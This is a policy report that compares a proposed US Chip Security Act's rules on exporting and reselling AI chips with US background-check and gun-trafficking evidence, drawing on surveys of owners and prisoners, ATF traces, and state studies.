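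The power also covers only chips "being exported, re-exported, or in-country-transferred to a foreign country". The wording is awkward, because an in-country transfer happens within a country, not "to" one, and other parts of the draft use "to or within" or "to or in". Commerce would presumably read the phrase as including resales inside Malaysia, but a reseller there who objected to a demand for information could argue that it doesn't.

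Several other provisions affect private sellers:

- The draft covers both chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, so taking the modules out of a server and selling them one by one would not avoid the rule. Commerce must keep the list to products designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes ordinary gaming cards even if someone uses them for AI.
- Companies that only fabricate chips for others are exempt from the security-mechanism requirement. The exemption would help TSMC, which makes the chips that Nvidia designs. Because the power to demand information expressly mentions manufacture, TSMC might still have to answer questions.
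- A US-headquartered company could satisfy the mechanism requirement by attesting that it keeps secure control of its chips abroad. The 2025 draft asked for control and operation; the new one adds repair and disposal. A cloud company that relied on an attestation would therefore have to account for chips it sold as surplus.
- Nothing in the section may be read as directing Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States.

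Under the last provision, this bill would not require anyone to report the sale from Ohio to Texas. The provision is a rule for interpreting the section and does not expressly forbid Commerce from regulating domestic sales under another power. But the rest of the section concerns chips that go abroad, and the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS no general duty to collect reports of domestic resales. A domestic notification rule would almost certainly require a separate decision by Congress.

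The security-mechanism requirement may affect a small reseller more than any reporting requirement. It applies to every covered product that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country, with no exception for used goods. A company in Singapore that bought servers in 2024, before any such rule existed, might have to install approved software on them or arrange an audit before reselling them in 2028. Complying would probably be easier for a firm that resells a thousand servers a year than for a university that resells two and might not know the requirement exists. Commerce could reduce the burden, because the draft lets it vary the mechanism by region and by party.

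### Why the duty falls on chipmakers

Supporters of the bill mostly describe it as a rule for the companies that make chips. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to approve the bill, said it would require "advanced chip manufacturers" to adopt measures against smuggling. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bill, wants every chip that leaves the United States to have a tag showing its destination country.

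There is a good practical case for starting with chipmakers. A handful of companies design nearly all these chips, and they can build a location check into software that every owner runs. The check keeps working after a resale, so the authority does not have to rely on the reseller to know the law or be honest. This isn't possible for guns, because a pistol cannot transmit its location. If the only goal is to detect chips that have entered China, a working location check would be better than a law requiring every private seller in Asia to file a form.

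But it would not show the government who has the chip. Warren's tag shows a country, which is enough to enforce an export ban but not to keep a register of holders. The bill's optional record of end users could fill this gap, but only if people supply the names.

Companies object more to the tracking itself than to the list of people who must report. *Tech* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described significant opposition in the technology industry to this bill and two related ones. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported in Arabic on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia and other firms in an industry group argued that chip tracking is untested and may not be technically feasible. If they are right, it matters more who has to report, because reports from people would have to replace the tracking software.

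On 30 November, Nvidia announced that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits. This weakens the case Nvidia's side had made, because it suggests that tracking is feasible for at least some large fleets. The requirement would help much less with second-hand sales, because a company that buys used servers from a neocloud has no contract with Nvidia unless the original terms also bind later owners.

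The bill's expected cost also gives a rough idea of its scope. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version approved by the House committee would require Congress to fund $12 million in spending through 2031. That would pay for a modest office to write rules and follow up on alarms. It seems small for processing a notice every time a chip changes hands, although a simple online form might not cost much to run.

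### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The committee's text called for security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Huizenga's June draft replaced that phrase with "to the extent consistent with" the Commerce Department's own recommendations to Congress, which gives the department more freedom to ask for less.

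Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version. In July, *Tech* reported that senior senators planned to include the Chip Security Act in an amendment to the Senate version, but the Senate withdrew its motion to take up the defence bill on 23 July, according to BillTrack50. Negotiators from the two chambers instead worked out a joint text during the autumn. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates were more confident of success after news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese agent.

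On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and the two related bills in the defence bill. People familiar with the talks, cited by Al-Eqtisadiah, said his was the last approval negotiators needed. They expected the joint text within days, with only slight changes to the three bills. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and President Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending.

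The negotiators had not published their wording by 4 December, so the rules on who must report could still differ from those in Huizenga's June draft. If the bill became law in December with the June draft's deadlines, Commerce would have to propose its regulations by about September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year. Until then, even a large distributor would not know whether it had to report.

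### Which sellers the rules would bind

Neither draft would require anyone to report a sale inside the United States, and neither do existing export rules. The table therefore covers only chips that leave the country or are already abroad. Its second column covers the export declaration, which applies only to shipments from the United States. The last two columns separately cover the optional reporting rule in the June 2026 draft and Commerce's power to demand information. That power clearly covers sales across a border but may not cover resales within one foreign country.

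| Seller | Export declaration today | August 2025 draft: report a diversion | June 2026 draft: report a failed check | June 2026 draft: answer Commerce's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Bound when it exports | Bound if it holds a licence or other authorisation | Unclear | Bound |
| Server maker | Bound when it exports | Bound if it holds a licence or other authorisation | Unclear | Bound |
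| Distributor | Bound when it exports | Bound if it holds a licence or other authorisation | Unclear | Bound |
| Cloud company selling surplus | Bound when it exports | Not bound, unless it obtained its own authorisation | Unclear | Bound |
| Broker who never owns the chips | Not bound, unless he acts as the exporter or its filing agent | Not bound, unless he obtained his own authorisation | Unclear | Unclear, but probably bound |
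| Individual selling one server | Bound when she exports | Not bound, unless she obtained her own authorisation | Unclear | Bound |

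## What surveys of gun owners show about acquisitions without a check

No federal record shows who owns ordinary guns, so researchers estimate how many are acquired without a background check by asking owners how they got theirs. For about twenty years, politicians and campaigners relied on an estimate that 40 percent of US gun sales take place without a check. It came from a 1994 survey whose interviewers did not directly ask about checks. In 2015, researchers asked directly and arrived at 22 percent, a figure that covers gifts and inheritances as well as sales.

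### Where the 40 percent came from

In *Guns in America* (1996), Cook and Ludwig analysed telephone interviews with more than 2,500 adults from November and December 1994. Interviewers asked gun owners how they got their latest gun, who supplied it, and whether the supplier was a licensed dealer. Only 251 respondents had acquired a gun in the previous two years. Of those, 73 percent had bought it and 19 percent had received it as a gift. Cook and Ludwig put inheritances at 5 percent in a shorter version for the Justice Department, also called *Guns in America* (1997).

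Cook and Ludwig's estimate of the share of acquisitions that came from dealers depended on how they treated doubtful answers. Fifty-seven percent of recent acquisitions were cash purchases from a shop or other seller that the buyer was sure held a licence. Adding trades, and purchases from sellers who were only probably licensed, raised the share to 64 percent. It reached 74 percent if they also counted gifts and inheritances that recipients said came from a dealer, presumably because someone else had paid. In 1996 they concluded that dealers handled 60 to 70 percent of acquisitions, and in 1997 they wrote "approximately 60 percent", which leaves the well-known 40 percent as the remainder.

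NRA-ILA (2015), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected that the sample was small and that people's accounts of their own purchases are unreliable. With 251 people, chance could move the result by about six percentage points either way, which is less than the spread between the estimates under Cook and Ludwig's different definitions. NRA-ILA also pointed out that the Brady Act had been in force for only eight months, so most of the two-year period came before dealers had any federal duty to run checks. That is a good reason not to treat 40 percent as the share of guns sold without a check, but it doesn't show that the figure was too high, because many dealer sales had no federal check either.

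The more serious mistake was to apply the 40 percent figure to sales, since it also counted gifts and inheritances. When Cook and Ludwig left those out, the share without a check fell to between 14 and 22 percent, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Politicians still used the old figure. Hillary Clinton told a rally in 2015 that 40 percent of guns are sold at gun shows and online, according to the news site The Trace, although gun shows and flea markets together supplied only 4 percent of the recent acquisitions in the 1994 survey. NRA-ILA's *WaPo Gives Sanders Four Pinocchios for False 'Gun Show Loophole' Claim* (2018) reported that the Washington Post's fact-checker gave Senator Bernie Sanders its worst rating for repeating the 40 percent figure that year.

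### Asking about the check itself

Miller, Hepburn and Azrael (2017), in *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks*, used a 2015 online survey of 1,613 adult gun owners from a panel that a polling company had recruited to represent the country. They asked owners when and where they had acquired their latest gun and whether they had bought it. They also asked whether the owners had gone through a background check or had to show a firearm licence or permit, and counted a yes to either as a check.

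The table gives their results with 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how much each figure could vary by chance depending on who was surveyed. PolitiFact (2018) reported the share for purchases of all kinds, and The Trace reported the shares for friends and for online purchases.

| Owners | Share without a check | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired a gun in the past two years, by any means | 22% | 16–27% |
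| Bought a gun in the past two years, from any seller | 13% | not reported |
| Bought privately in the past two years | 50% | 35–65% |
| Bought privately, in states that regulated private sales | 26% | 5–47% |
| Bought privately, in states that did not | 57% | 40–75% |
| Bought their latest gun from a friend or acquaintance | 77% | not reported |
| Bought their latest gun online | 45% | not reported |

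Miller and his co-authors counted any purchase made outside a store or pawnshop as private. That includes purchases at gun shows, where licensed dealers also sell and must run checks. The 50 percent figure therefore probably understates how often sales by unlicensed sellers go unchecked. The 77 percent figure for friends and acquaintances is likely to be closer to the true rate. The figure for online purchases is weak because they made up only about 2 percent of recent acquisitions in the survey, so it must rest on very few respondents.

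Gifts and inheritances matter more than one would expect from the argument over "sales". In the 2015 survey, gifts made up about 8 percent of acquisitions from the past two years and inheritances about 4 percent. According to The Trace, 80 percent of recent acquirers had bought their gun. If 13 percent of those buyers had no check, unchecked purchases account for 10 or 11 of the 22 percentage points. The other half must come from gifts, inheritances and other transfers without a sale, and well over half of those transfers must have had no check. A rule that covered only sales would not affect these transfers, even if everyone complied with it.

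The fall from 40 to 22 percent is an imperfect measure of progress. Northeastern University's *New study finds 1 in 5 US gun owners obtained firearm without background check* quotes Miller as unsure how much of it reflects the change in questions. The mix of acquisitions also changed, since gifts and inheritances made up 24 percent of recent acquisitions in 1994, twice their share in 2015. The Trace suggested that checks had become more common after comparing recent acquisitions with guns that owners had acquired before 2010, 57 percent of them without a check. But people whose latest gun dates from before 2010 are not active buyers and are more likely to have inherited it. Among owners who had acquired their latest gun more than five years earlier, 21 percent had inherited it.

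### What owners may get wrong or leave out

Owners are not always sure when they got a gun. In the 2015 survey, 49 percent said they had acquired their latest gun within the past five years, but 62 percent reported acquiring at least one gun in that time. Some may have since disposed of the gun, while others probably remembered an older acquisition as more recent than it was. If owners also misdated older acquisitions to the two-year period, the 22 percent is somewhat too high, because older acquisitions less often involved a check. Embarrassment would make the figure too low, because an owner who knows that most people approve of checks may falsely claim to have had one.

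Buyers may also not know whether the seller ran a check. *Firearm transactions and background checks in Missouri, USA in 2020* (Weigend Vargas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from 361 people's answers that 18.5 percent of sales by licensed dealers involved no check, although federal law requires dealers to ensure that a check is done. Some of those dealers may have broken the law. It seems at least as likely that some buyers filled in a form and didn't realise that the dealer had then queried a database.

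Permits also complicate the count. In some states, a buyer who passes a check to get a permit can then buy guns without another check. In Texas, for example, someone with a state licence to carry a handgun can skip the check at a dealer (Kertscher 2022, *No proof for claim in wake of Uvalde*). Miller and his co-authors reasonably counted a permit as a check, because someone had screened the buyer at some point. But a private seller who accepts a permit may leave no record of the transfer, so a survey can count a sale as checked even though no authority could trace it.

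The survey covered people who still owned a gun and were willing to tell a polling company about it. It would miss someone who bought a pistol and passed it on a month later, unless he owned another gun. People who are legally barred from having guns also have good reason not to report them. Surveys of prisoners give a better view of how those people get guns.

Each owner also described only their latest gun, so someone who acquired twenty in two years counts the same as someone who acquired one. Using the 1994 survey, Cook and Ludwig counted at most one acquisition per person and estimated about 4.4 million new guns a year, while federal figures on manufacture, imports and exports implied 7.2 million. People who bought several guns probably account for part of the difference. If frequent buyers use dealers more or less often than everyone else, the share of guns acquired without a check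 will differ from the share of owners whose latest gun was acquired that way.

### Later surveys and the best current figure

The same research group surveyed 2,950 gun owners in 2019. Kertscher reports that 24 percent of owners in states with universal background check laws, and 12 percent in states without them, had got their latest gun without a check, whether they bought it or received it as a gift. He very probably reversed the two groups, because *Can universal background checks curb gun violence?* (The Journalist's Resource, 2019, updated 2022) summarises the same paper as finding that buyers were more likely to undergo a check where state law required it.

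Research from 2025 and 2026 covers narrower groups. Weigend Vargas and colleagues found that 44 percent of all gun transactions in Missouri in 2020 involved no check, twice the national figure from 2015. The share was 83 percent for purchases from private sellers the buyer knew and 78 percent for transfers without a sale. Missouri had no law requiring checks on private sales, and 2020 was an unusual year for gun buying, so the result does not mean the national share has doubled. *Privately made firearm in the US* (2026) covers guns made outside licensed factories, often at home from parts. Of 40 people who had recently acquired one, 67 percent reported a check, with an interval of 49 to 82 percent.

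The best national estimate of the share of recent acquisitions made without a check remains 22 percent. Cook, whose own survey the study replaced, titled his editorial on it "At last, a good estimate of the magnitude of the private-sale loophole", according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HICRC article estimates that over 20% of firearm acquisitions*. The 2019 round is larger, newer and better for comparing groups of states. Its two shares imply a national figure between 12 and 24 percent, which fits the earlier estimate.

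Someone designing a transfer report needs to know instead what share of transfers bypass dealers altogether. The 1994 survey asked about that share, so its figure, though discredited, is more relevant here than the 22 percent. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (2026) gives a range of 28 to 43 percent from surveys, but notes that no reliable measure of private transfers exists. A gun register that relied on dealers alone might therefore miss about a third of transfers.

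### Whether state law halves the gap

In the 2015 survey, 57 percent of private purchasers in states that did not regulate private sales had no background check, compared with 26 percent in states that did. This difference does not show that a state law halves the share, because Miller and his co-authors compared two groups of states at one time, and the states in those groups already differed before any of them passed a law. *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies in Oregon and Washington* says the share "decreases to 26%" where such laws are in effect, but the survey did not measure change over time.

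In states that did not regulate private sales, 43 percent of private purchasers still reported a check or a permit, perhaps because they had bought from a dealer at a gun show or because a cautious seller had asked for one. If such habits were already more common in the states that later regulated private sales, part of the difference between the two groups of states predates the laws. This is plausible because legislators find it easier to require what many of their voters already do. Some states also require a permit to buy a gun, and the survey counted a permit as a check. Permit systems may therefore explain part of the result in the regulated states, and that part would not carry over to a state that only requires private sales to go through a dealer.

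The estimates are also very imprecise. An interval of 5 to 47 percent is about as wide as a simple random sample of 17 people would give. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the groups at 4 to 58 percentage points, so the law could nearly eliminate unchecked purchases or have little effect. The 2019 round found a similar ratio among far more people, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it also compared people in different states.

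People's answers may exaggerate the difference, because an owner who skipped a check where that is a crime has an extra reason to deny it. Miller and his co-authors also grouped owners by where they lived, which is not always where they got the gun. A better test is to count checks before and after a state changes its law. According to the Oregon and Washington paper, earlier studies of this kind did not reliably find an increase in checks.

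The surveys are better evidence that some people ignore these laws. California has required checks on nearly all gun sales since 1991, but in a 2018 survey 17 percent of owners who had bought their latest gun there since then reported no check, according to The Journalist's Resource. Some may not have noticed the check, and others may not have known the law. *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households* reports that in the 2019 survey, 11 percent of gun owners wrongly believed that their state required no check on private sales, and many more were unsure. In a separate 2016 survey, only 46 percent of 238 private sellers thought they were responsible for finding out whether the buyer could legally have a gun. Gun owners are unsure of these rules despite a prominent national debate about background checks. A laboratory selling its only AI server would probably know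 less about its duties, although it is more likely to have legal advice.

### Seventy-eight percent checked, and millions unchecked

Gun-rights advocates can fairly say that most acquisitions already involve a check. Seventy-eight percent of recent acquirers had one, as did 87 percent of those who bought their gun.

Gun-control advocates can also fairly say that millions of guns change hands without a background check. The 2015 survey implies that Americans acquired about 70 million guns in five years, or 14 million a year. If 22 percent of those were acquired without a check, that is about 3 million guns a year. Nearly 30 million adults acquired guns between 2021 and 2024, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Nearly 30 million acquire guns amid pandemic, including 11 million first-time owners*. If the 2015 share still held, between 5 and 8 million of them got their latest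 gun without a check.

Both sides use the same survey figures, and the errors come from applying them to the wrong group. The gun-control organisation Giffords states that 22 percent of gun owners "bought" their latest gun without a check. That figure covers only people who had acquired a gun in the past two years, and it includes gifts; for purchases alone, it is 13 percent. The commentator Matthew Dowd said in 2022 that half of the guns sold in Texas go unchecked. Kertscher found no Texas data to support this, and the 50 percent in the 2015 survey applies only to private purchases nationwide.

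Cook told The Trace that the lower estimate strengthens the case for a universal requirement, because covering the remaining 22 percent would be cheaper than covering 40 percent. The lower estimate does mean fewer extra checks, but the sales now made without one are often between people who know each other. Those sales may be the hardest to change, because a seller who trusts the buyer sees little reason to drive to a dealer and pay for a check.

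## What prisoner surveys, gun traces and trafficking cases show about diverted guns

People who commit crimes with guns rarely buy them from licensed dealers. Most get them from friends, relatives or illegal sellers. Prisoners can describe how they got their guns, police traces usually identify the first retail buyer, and federal trafficking cases show some of what happens in between.

### How prisoners got their guns

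In 2016, the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics interviewed 24,848 inmates in 364 state and federal prisons, in its first such survey since 2004. From the answers, Alper and Glaze (2019) estimated in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* that 287,400 prisoners, about one in five, had a gun with them during the crime that put them in prison. Litigants still rely on the 2016 results, as in Poway Weapons & Gear's *Plaintiffs’ Request for Judicial Notice* (2026), filed in a California case.

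The shares below add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some prisoners named several sources.

| How the prisoner got the gun | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| From the street or the underground market | 43.2% |
| As a gift, or bought for the prisoner by someone else | 10.8% |
| Bought or traded from a relative or friend | 8.0% |
| Borrowed or rented from a relative or friend | 6.5% |
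| From a gun shop, pawnshop, flea market or gun show | 10.1% |
| Found at the scene of the crime, or taken from the victim | 6.9% |
| Stolen by the prisoner | 6.4% |
| Brought by someone else | 4.6% |
| Other or unclear | 5.9% |

Among armed prisoners, 0.8 percent got their gun at a gun show and 8.2 percent from a licensed dealer, and 6.7 percent reported a background check. Some of these prisoners could presumably still buy a gun lawfully at the time, since the survey covered everyone who was armed, not only those whom the law barred from buying one. The retail share also varies by crime. It was about 14 percent for armed prisoners convicted of homicide and 4 percent for those convicted of robbery, by a rough calculation from Alper and Glaze's figures.

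Nearly every gun in the United States is first sold lawfully by a licensed dealer, so somebody moved the prisoners' guns out of the legal market, and the prisoners may not know who. Larry Keane of the gun industry's trade association took the survey results as proof that criminals rarely get guns from retailers (Keane (2019), in *Inmate Survey*), but the results show this only for the last handover.

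The survey's categories make it hard to see how guns first left lawful possession. "The street" includes drug dealers, criminal gangs and middlemen for stolen goods, so a prisoner who bought a stolen pistol from a middleman is counted there. The 6.4 percent for theft covers only prisoners who stole the gun themselves. The 10.8 percent for gifts also includes guns that someone else bought for the prisoner, some of which were probably straw purchases. The survey therefore cannot be used to rank theft, straw purchases and private sales as sources of diverted guns.

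It does show that relatives and friends gave, bought or lent prisoners about twice as many guns as they sold them.

Cook, Parker and Pollack asked more detailed questions of a much smaller group. In autumn 2013, their interviewer spoke to 99 inmates awaiting trial in Cook County Jail in Chicago. *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, 2015) reports that the sheriff had selected them for their involvement with guns and gangs, and that the researchers guaranteed them anonymity. Only two had bought a gun at a gun store, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon. They rarely stole guns. Most got them from people they knew and trusted, according to *Study Finds That Chicago Criminals Get Guns From Friends, Family* (Washington Free Beacon, 2015). They avoided strangers for fear of a robbery or a police sting, according to *Survey Shows Where Criminals Get Guns* (America's 1st Freedom,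 2015).

Buyers and sellers seem to trust each other more in the Chicago answers than in the national survey, but the two may describe much the same deals. A drug dealer whom the buyer has known for years counts as "the street" in the national survey and as an acquaintance in the Chicago study. The share who buy from stores is also uncertain. *Sources of Guns to Dangerous People* (Cook 2016) put it at 11 percent of Chicago gun offenders, well above two in 99.

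Inmates may lie in either study. An inmate protecting a relative or friend might say the gun came "off the street," so the national survey may understate how many guns come from friends and relatives. About 30 percent of the eligible prisoners selected for that survey didn't take part, and more than a tenth of the prisoners who had been armed gave no usable answer about where they got the gun. The jail study covers one city and a group the sheriff picked, so its percentages don't apply to the whole country.

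### Where a trace stops

When police want to know where a pistol they found came from, they send ATF its maker, model, calibre and serial number. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023), staff first check the description, because police initially misidentify the gun in about 30 percent of requests. Staff then search records the agency already holds, such as dealers' reports of thefts and multiple handgun sales. If nothing matches, they ask the manufacturer which wholesaler received the pistol, the wholesaler which shop received it, and the shop who bought it. Each licensee has 24 hours to answer. Old forms from closed dealers helped complete 46 percent of the requests from 2022 and 2023, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

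The trace usually ends with that first retail buyer, but it can go further if the gun returns to a dealer. For example, if an owner sells the pistol to a pawnshop, the pawnshop must record both the purchase and the next sale. But ATF still has to find the pawnshop, and the manufacturer's records lead only to the original shop.

To help with this, ATF requires some dealers to send it a list of the used guns they acquire. The requirement applies to dealers who had at least 25 guns traced to them in the previous year within three years of sale. Every quarter they report serial numbers and dates, but they keep customers' names in their own records. From 2000 to 2021 they listed 10.6 million used guns, 190,598 of which later turned up in traces. The lists are a limited kind of transfer report. They let ATF identify the dealer to ask about a gun.

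Most guns that police trace have changed hands since a dealer sold them. In 2022 and 2023, ATF traced 824,823 guns to a purchaser. Police knew who had the gun in 566,129 of those cases, and in 81 percent of these it was someone other than the purchaser. For each gun found with someone else, the dealers' records are missing at least one transfer, which could be a sale, gift, loan or theft.

A detective then has to rely on the purchaser's account. The purchaser may say she sold the pistol to a man at a gun show and never asked his name. That sale may be lawful in a state that doesn't regulate private sales, but a straw purchaser might tell the same story to protect the real buyer. The purchaser may instead say the pistol was stolen. Federal law doesn't require private owners to report thefts, so the lack of a theft report proves little. The detective has neither the next person's name nor independent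 evidence of how the purchaser parted with the gun.

A reporting duty would help even if criminals ignored it. If the purchaser had reported the sale, the detective would have the next name. If she hadn't, she would have to explain why, and failing to report could be an offence. Investigators could then trace the gun through every owner who obeyed the law to the first one who didn't. At present the trace stops at the first private transfer, even if both parties were honest.

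Traces are much weaker evidence of where criminals in general get guns. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2024) warns that traced guns aren't a random sample, because police choose which guns to submit and don't trace every gun used in a crime. Some traced guns were part of an investigation but have no other known link to a crime. Police recorded about 9 percent of the guns traced from 2019 to 2023 as "found". Outside researchers can do little to correct for this. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) notes that legal limits on sharing trace records have largely confined detailed research to local data.

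### Trafficking cases, by number and by guns

ATF also asked its agents to complete a survey on each trafficking investigation that they had opened between 2017 and 2021 and had since closed. It defined trafficking as moving one or more guns into the illegal market for a criminal purpose. The survey covered 9,708 investigations, and agents identified at least one route in 8,373 of them. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* counts both cases and guns for the ten most common routes:

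| Route | Cases | Share of cases | Guns | Average guns per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealing | 3,404 | 40.7% | 68,388 | 20 |
| Straw purchase | 3,305 | 39.5% | 37,749 | 11 |
| Theft from licensed dealers | 1,452 | 17.3% | 20,202 | 14 |
| Theft from private owners | 664 | 7.9% | 9,319 | 14 |
| Illegal export | 649 | 7.8% | 10,809 | 17 |
| Online marketplaces | 298 | 3.6% | 13,983 | 47 |
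| Unlicensed manufacture | 253 | 3.0% | 8,814 | 35 |
| Gun shows, flea markets and auctions | 250 | 3.0% | 14,775 | 59 |
| Social media | 227 | 2.7% | 6,287 | 28 |
| Corrupt licensed dealers | 136 | 1.6% | 7,795 | 57 |

Unlicensed dealing and straw purchases account for almost the same number of cases, but unlicensed dealing involved nearly twice as many guns. Gun shows, flea markets and auctions rank eighth by cases but fourth by guns, while theft from private owners falls from fourth to seventh. Cases involving corrupt dealers are rare, but each involves many guns. They made up almost 9 percent of cases in ATF's previous report of this kind, from 2000, although the two reports used different methods.

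The rows overlap because agents could name several routes for one case. A case involving an unlicensed dealer who sold at gun shows could appear in both rows, so adding the rows would count some guns twice. The prisoners' 0.8 percent may also understate the role of gun shows, since a trafficker can buy or sell there several steps before the gun reaches the person who uses it in a crime.

But agents linked guns to shootings more often in straw-purchase cases (24 percent) than in unlicensed-dealing cases (16 percent), counting only cases where they knew whether there was a link.

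Fifty-five cases involved more than 250 guns each. They made up under 1 percent of the cases with a recorded number of guns but accounted for 59 percent of all the guns. Cases with five guns or fewer made up 57 percent of the total and supplied 4 percent of the guns. The ranking by number of guns could therefore have been different if agents had missed or found a few big traffickers. A rule could also catch most traffickers and still miss most of the guns.

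The two leading routes, straw purchases and unlicensed dealing, change order by year and place. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* reports straw purchases in 40.8 percent of cases in 2020 and unlicensed dealing in 36.5 percent, with unlicensed dealing slightly ahead in 2021. In the Northwest, unlicensed dealing appeared in 49 percent of cases and straw purchases in 16 percent. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between markets, but it also reflects what local agents chose to investigate and which tips they received.

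When the findings came out in April 2024, Attorney General Merrick Garland said that police were increasingly finding unlicensed dealers' guns at crime scenes, according to AmmoLand's *DOJ Report Rebukes Some Government Claims on Gun Trafficking* (2024). The case counts are weak evidence of such a trend because they cover investigations rather than guns found at crime scenes. The share of investigations involving unlicensed dealers also changed little, from 41.0 percent in 2017 to 43.8 percent in 2021, with a dip in between.

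ATF agents have the least view of theft from private owners, because ATF has no direct jurisdiction over it. *Whose guns are stolen?*, a study of the victims of gun theft, cites estimates of 200,000 to 500,000 stolen guns a year. Even the low estimate amounts to a million guns over five years, more than a hundred times the 9,319 privately owned guns in ATF's theft cases. Many of those guns may never have reached a trafficker, but ATF's low count is not evidence that theft is a minor source.

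### Private sales against straw purchases and theft

ATF's *Summary and Conclusions* names "unregulated private sales" as the source of a significant flow of guns to prohibited people, citing the 68,388 guns that moved through unlicensed dealers. These sales were private if that means any sale without a licensed dealer, but they broke the licensing law rather than falling under an exemption from it, because ATF describes the sellers as people who bought guns mainly to resell them, which already required a licence.

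The case data show much less about the occasional seller whom the law does exempt. If a man sells his old pistol in good faith to a stranger who turns out to have a felony conviction, agents have little reason to open a trafficking case against him. Such sales could be a large or small source of crime guns, and we can't tell which from the cases or the prisoners' answers.

Explanations that blame straw purchases often overlap with those that blame private sales, because the same gun can pass through both. A straw purchaser makes a private transfer when handing the gun to the hidden buyer. Some straw purchasers supply an unlicensed dealer, who sells the gun again. Agents found both straw purchasing and unlicensed dealing in 778 cases.

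Opponents of wider checks can reasonably object that people who already lie on a federal form, or deal without a licence, won't start taking their customers to a licensed dealer. The best reply is that wider checks would make their offences easier to prove. To convict an unlicensed dealer now, prosecutors have to show that he was in the business of selling guns. Under a universal background check law, a single unchecked sale can be enough. Similarly, under a reporting duty, a straw purchaser could no longer describe the handover as an ordinary sale that nobody had to record.

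The same gun is also often stolen and then transferred privately. According to *Whose guns are stolen?*, theft is often how criminals' guns first enter the illegal market, even though the criminals often don't steal the guns themselves. The thief sells or gives the gun to someone else, and won't report the transfer even if the law requires it. Requiring owners to report thefts would still help detectives tell a stolen gun from one the owner had quietly sold.

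The time between a gun's sale by a dealer and its recovery suggests that deliberate diversion matters a great deal. Among guns that police recovered in ATF's trafficking cases and traced to a buyer, 39 percent had been sold by a dealer in the year before recovery. For all traced guns from 2017 to 2021, the share was about 25 percent, according to ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024). ATF treats recovery within three years of sale as a possible sign of trafficking, since someone who buys a gun to pass it on has no reason to keep it. But dealers had sold 54 percent of all traced guns more than three years before recovery, long enough for several lawful owners to have sold them on.

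Private transfers are clearly the main way criminals get guns, but guns may leave lawful ownership mainly by other routes. Straw purchases and unlicensed dealing dominate the cases that ATF investigated, and theft may rival either of them.

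## What background-check counts show after states covered private sales

When a state extends background checks to private sales, each seller who complies adds checks that the state would not otherwise have run. The more private sellers comply, the more the total should rise, so researchers can test compliance without relying on gun owners' memories. Checks rose clearly in Delaware and probably in Oregon, but hardly at all in Colorado and Washington.

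The 2015 survey gives a rough estimate of how much background checks should rise. If 22 percent of acquisitions had no check, checking all of them would add 22 checks to every 78, a rise of 28 percent. For purchases alone, of which 13 percent had no check, the rise would be 15 percent. State laws commonly exempt gifts between close relatives, so full compliance should raise checks by between 15 and 28 percent.

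### Comparing a state with a mixture of others

A before-and-after count of background checks can't by itself show the effect of a private-sale law, because gun sales swing widely for other reasons. Requests for checks in Oregon fell from 418,060 in 2020 to 261,134 in 2024, according to Oregon State Police's *2024 FICS Program Overview*, although the state's private-sale law was in force throughout.

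Researchers deal with this by building a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of states without such a law. They choose the weights so that checks in the mixture follow the same path as checks in the state they are studying until its law takes effect. Afterwards, the mixture serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute used this method in *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies in Oregon*, with monthly counts of handgun checks from 1999 to 2018 and 28 comparison states. They compared Washington with a weighted average of 45 percent Minnesota, 31 percent South Dakota, 17 percent Florida, and a little Alaska and Utah. After Washington's law took effect in December 2014, the state averaged 237.7 checks a month per 100,000 people, 4 percent more than the weighted average's 228.6. After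 Oregon's law took effect in August 2015, the state averaged 349.9 checks, 18 percent more than the 297.1 for its own weighted average.

To find out whether chance could produce such gaps, they repeated the exercise for each comparison state as if it had passed a law. Nine of the 28 states diverged from their mixtures at least as much as Washington did, so Washington's 4 percent gap could easily be due to chance. Only two of 27 diverged as much as Oregon, so Oregon's result falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

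An earlier analysis of the same kind used counts from Delaware, Colorado and Washington up to the end of 2016. Checks in Delaware rose by 22 to 34 percent, depending on the type of gun. Colorado and Washington showed no overall change, possibly because many private sellers did not comply.

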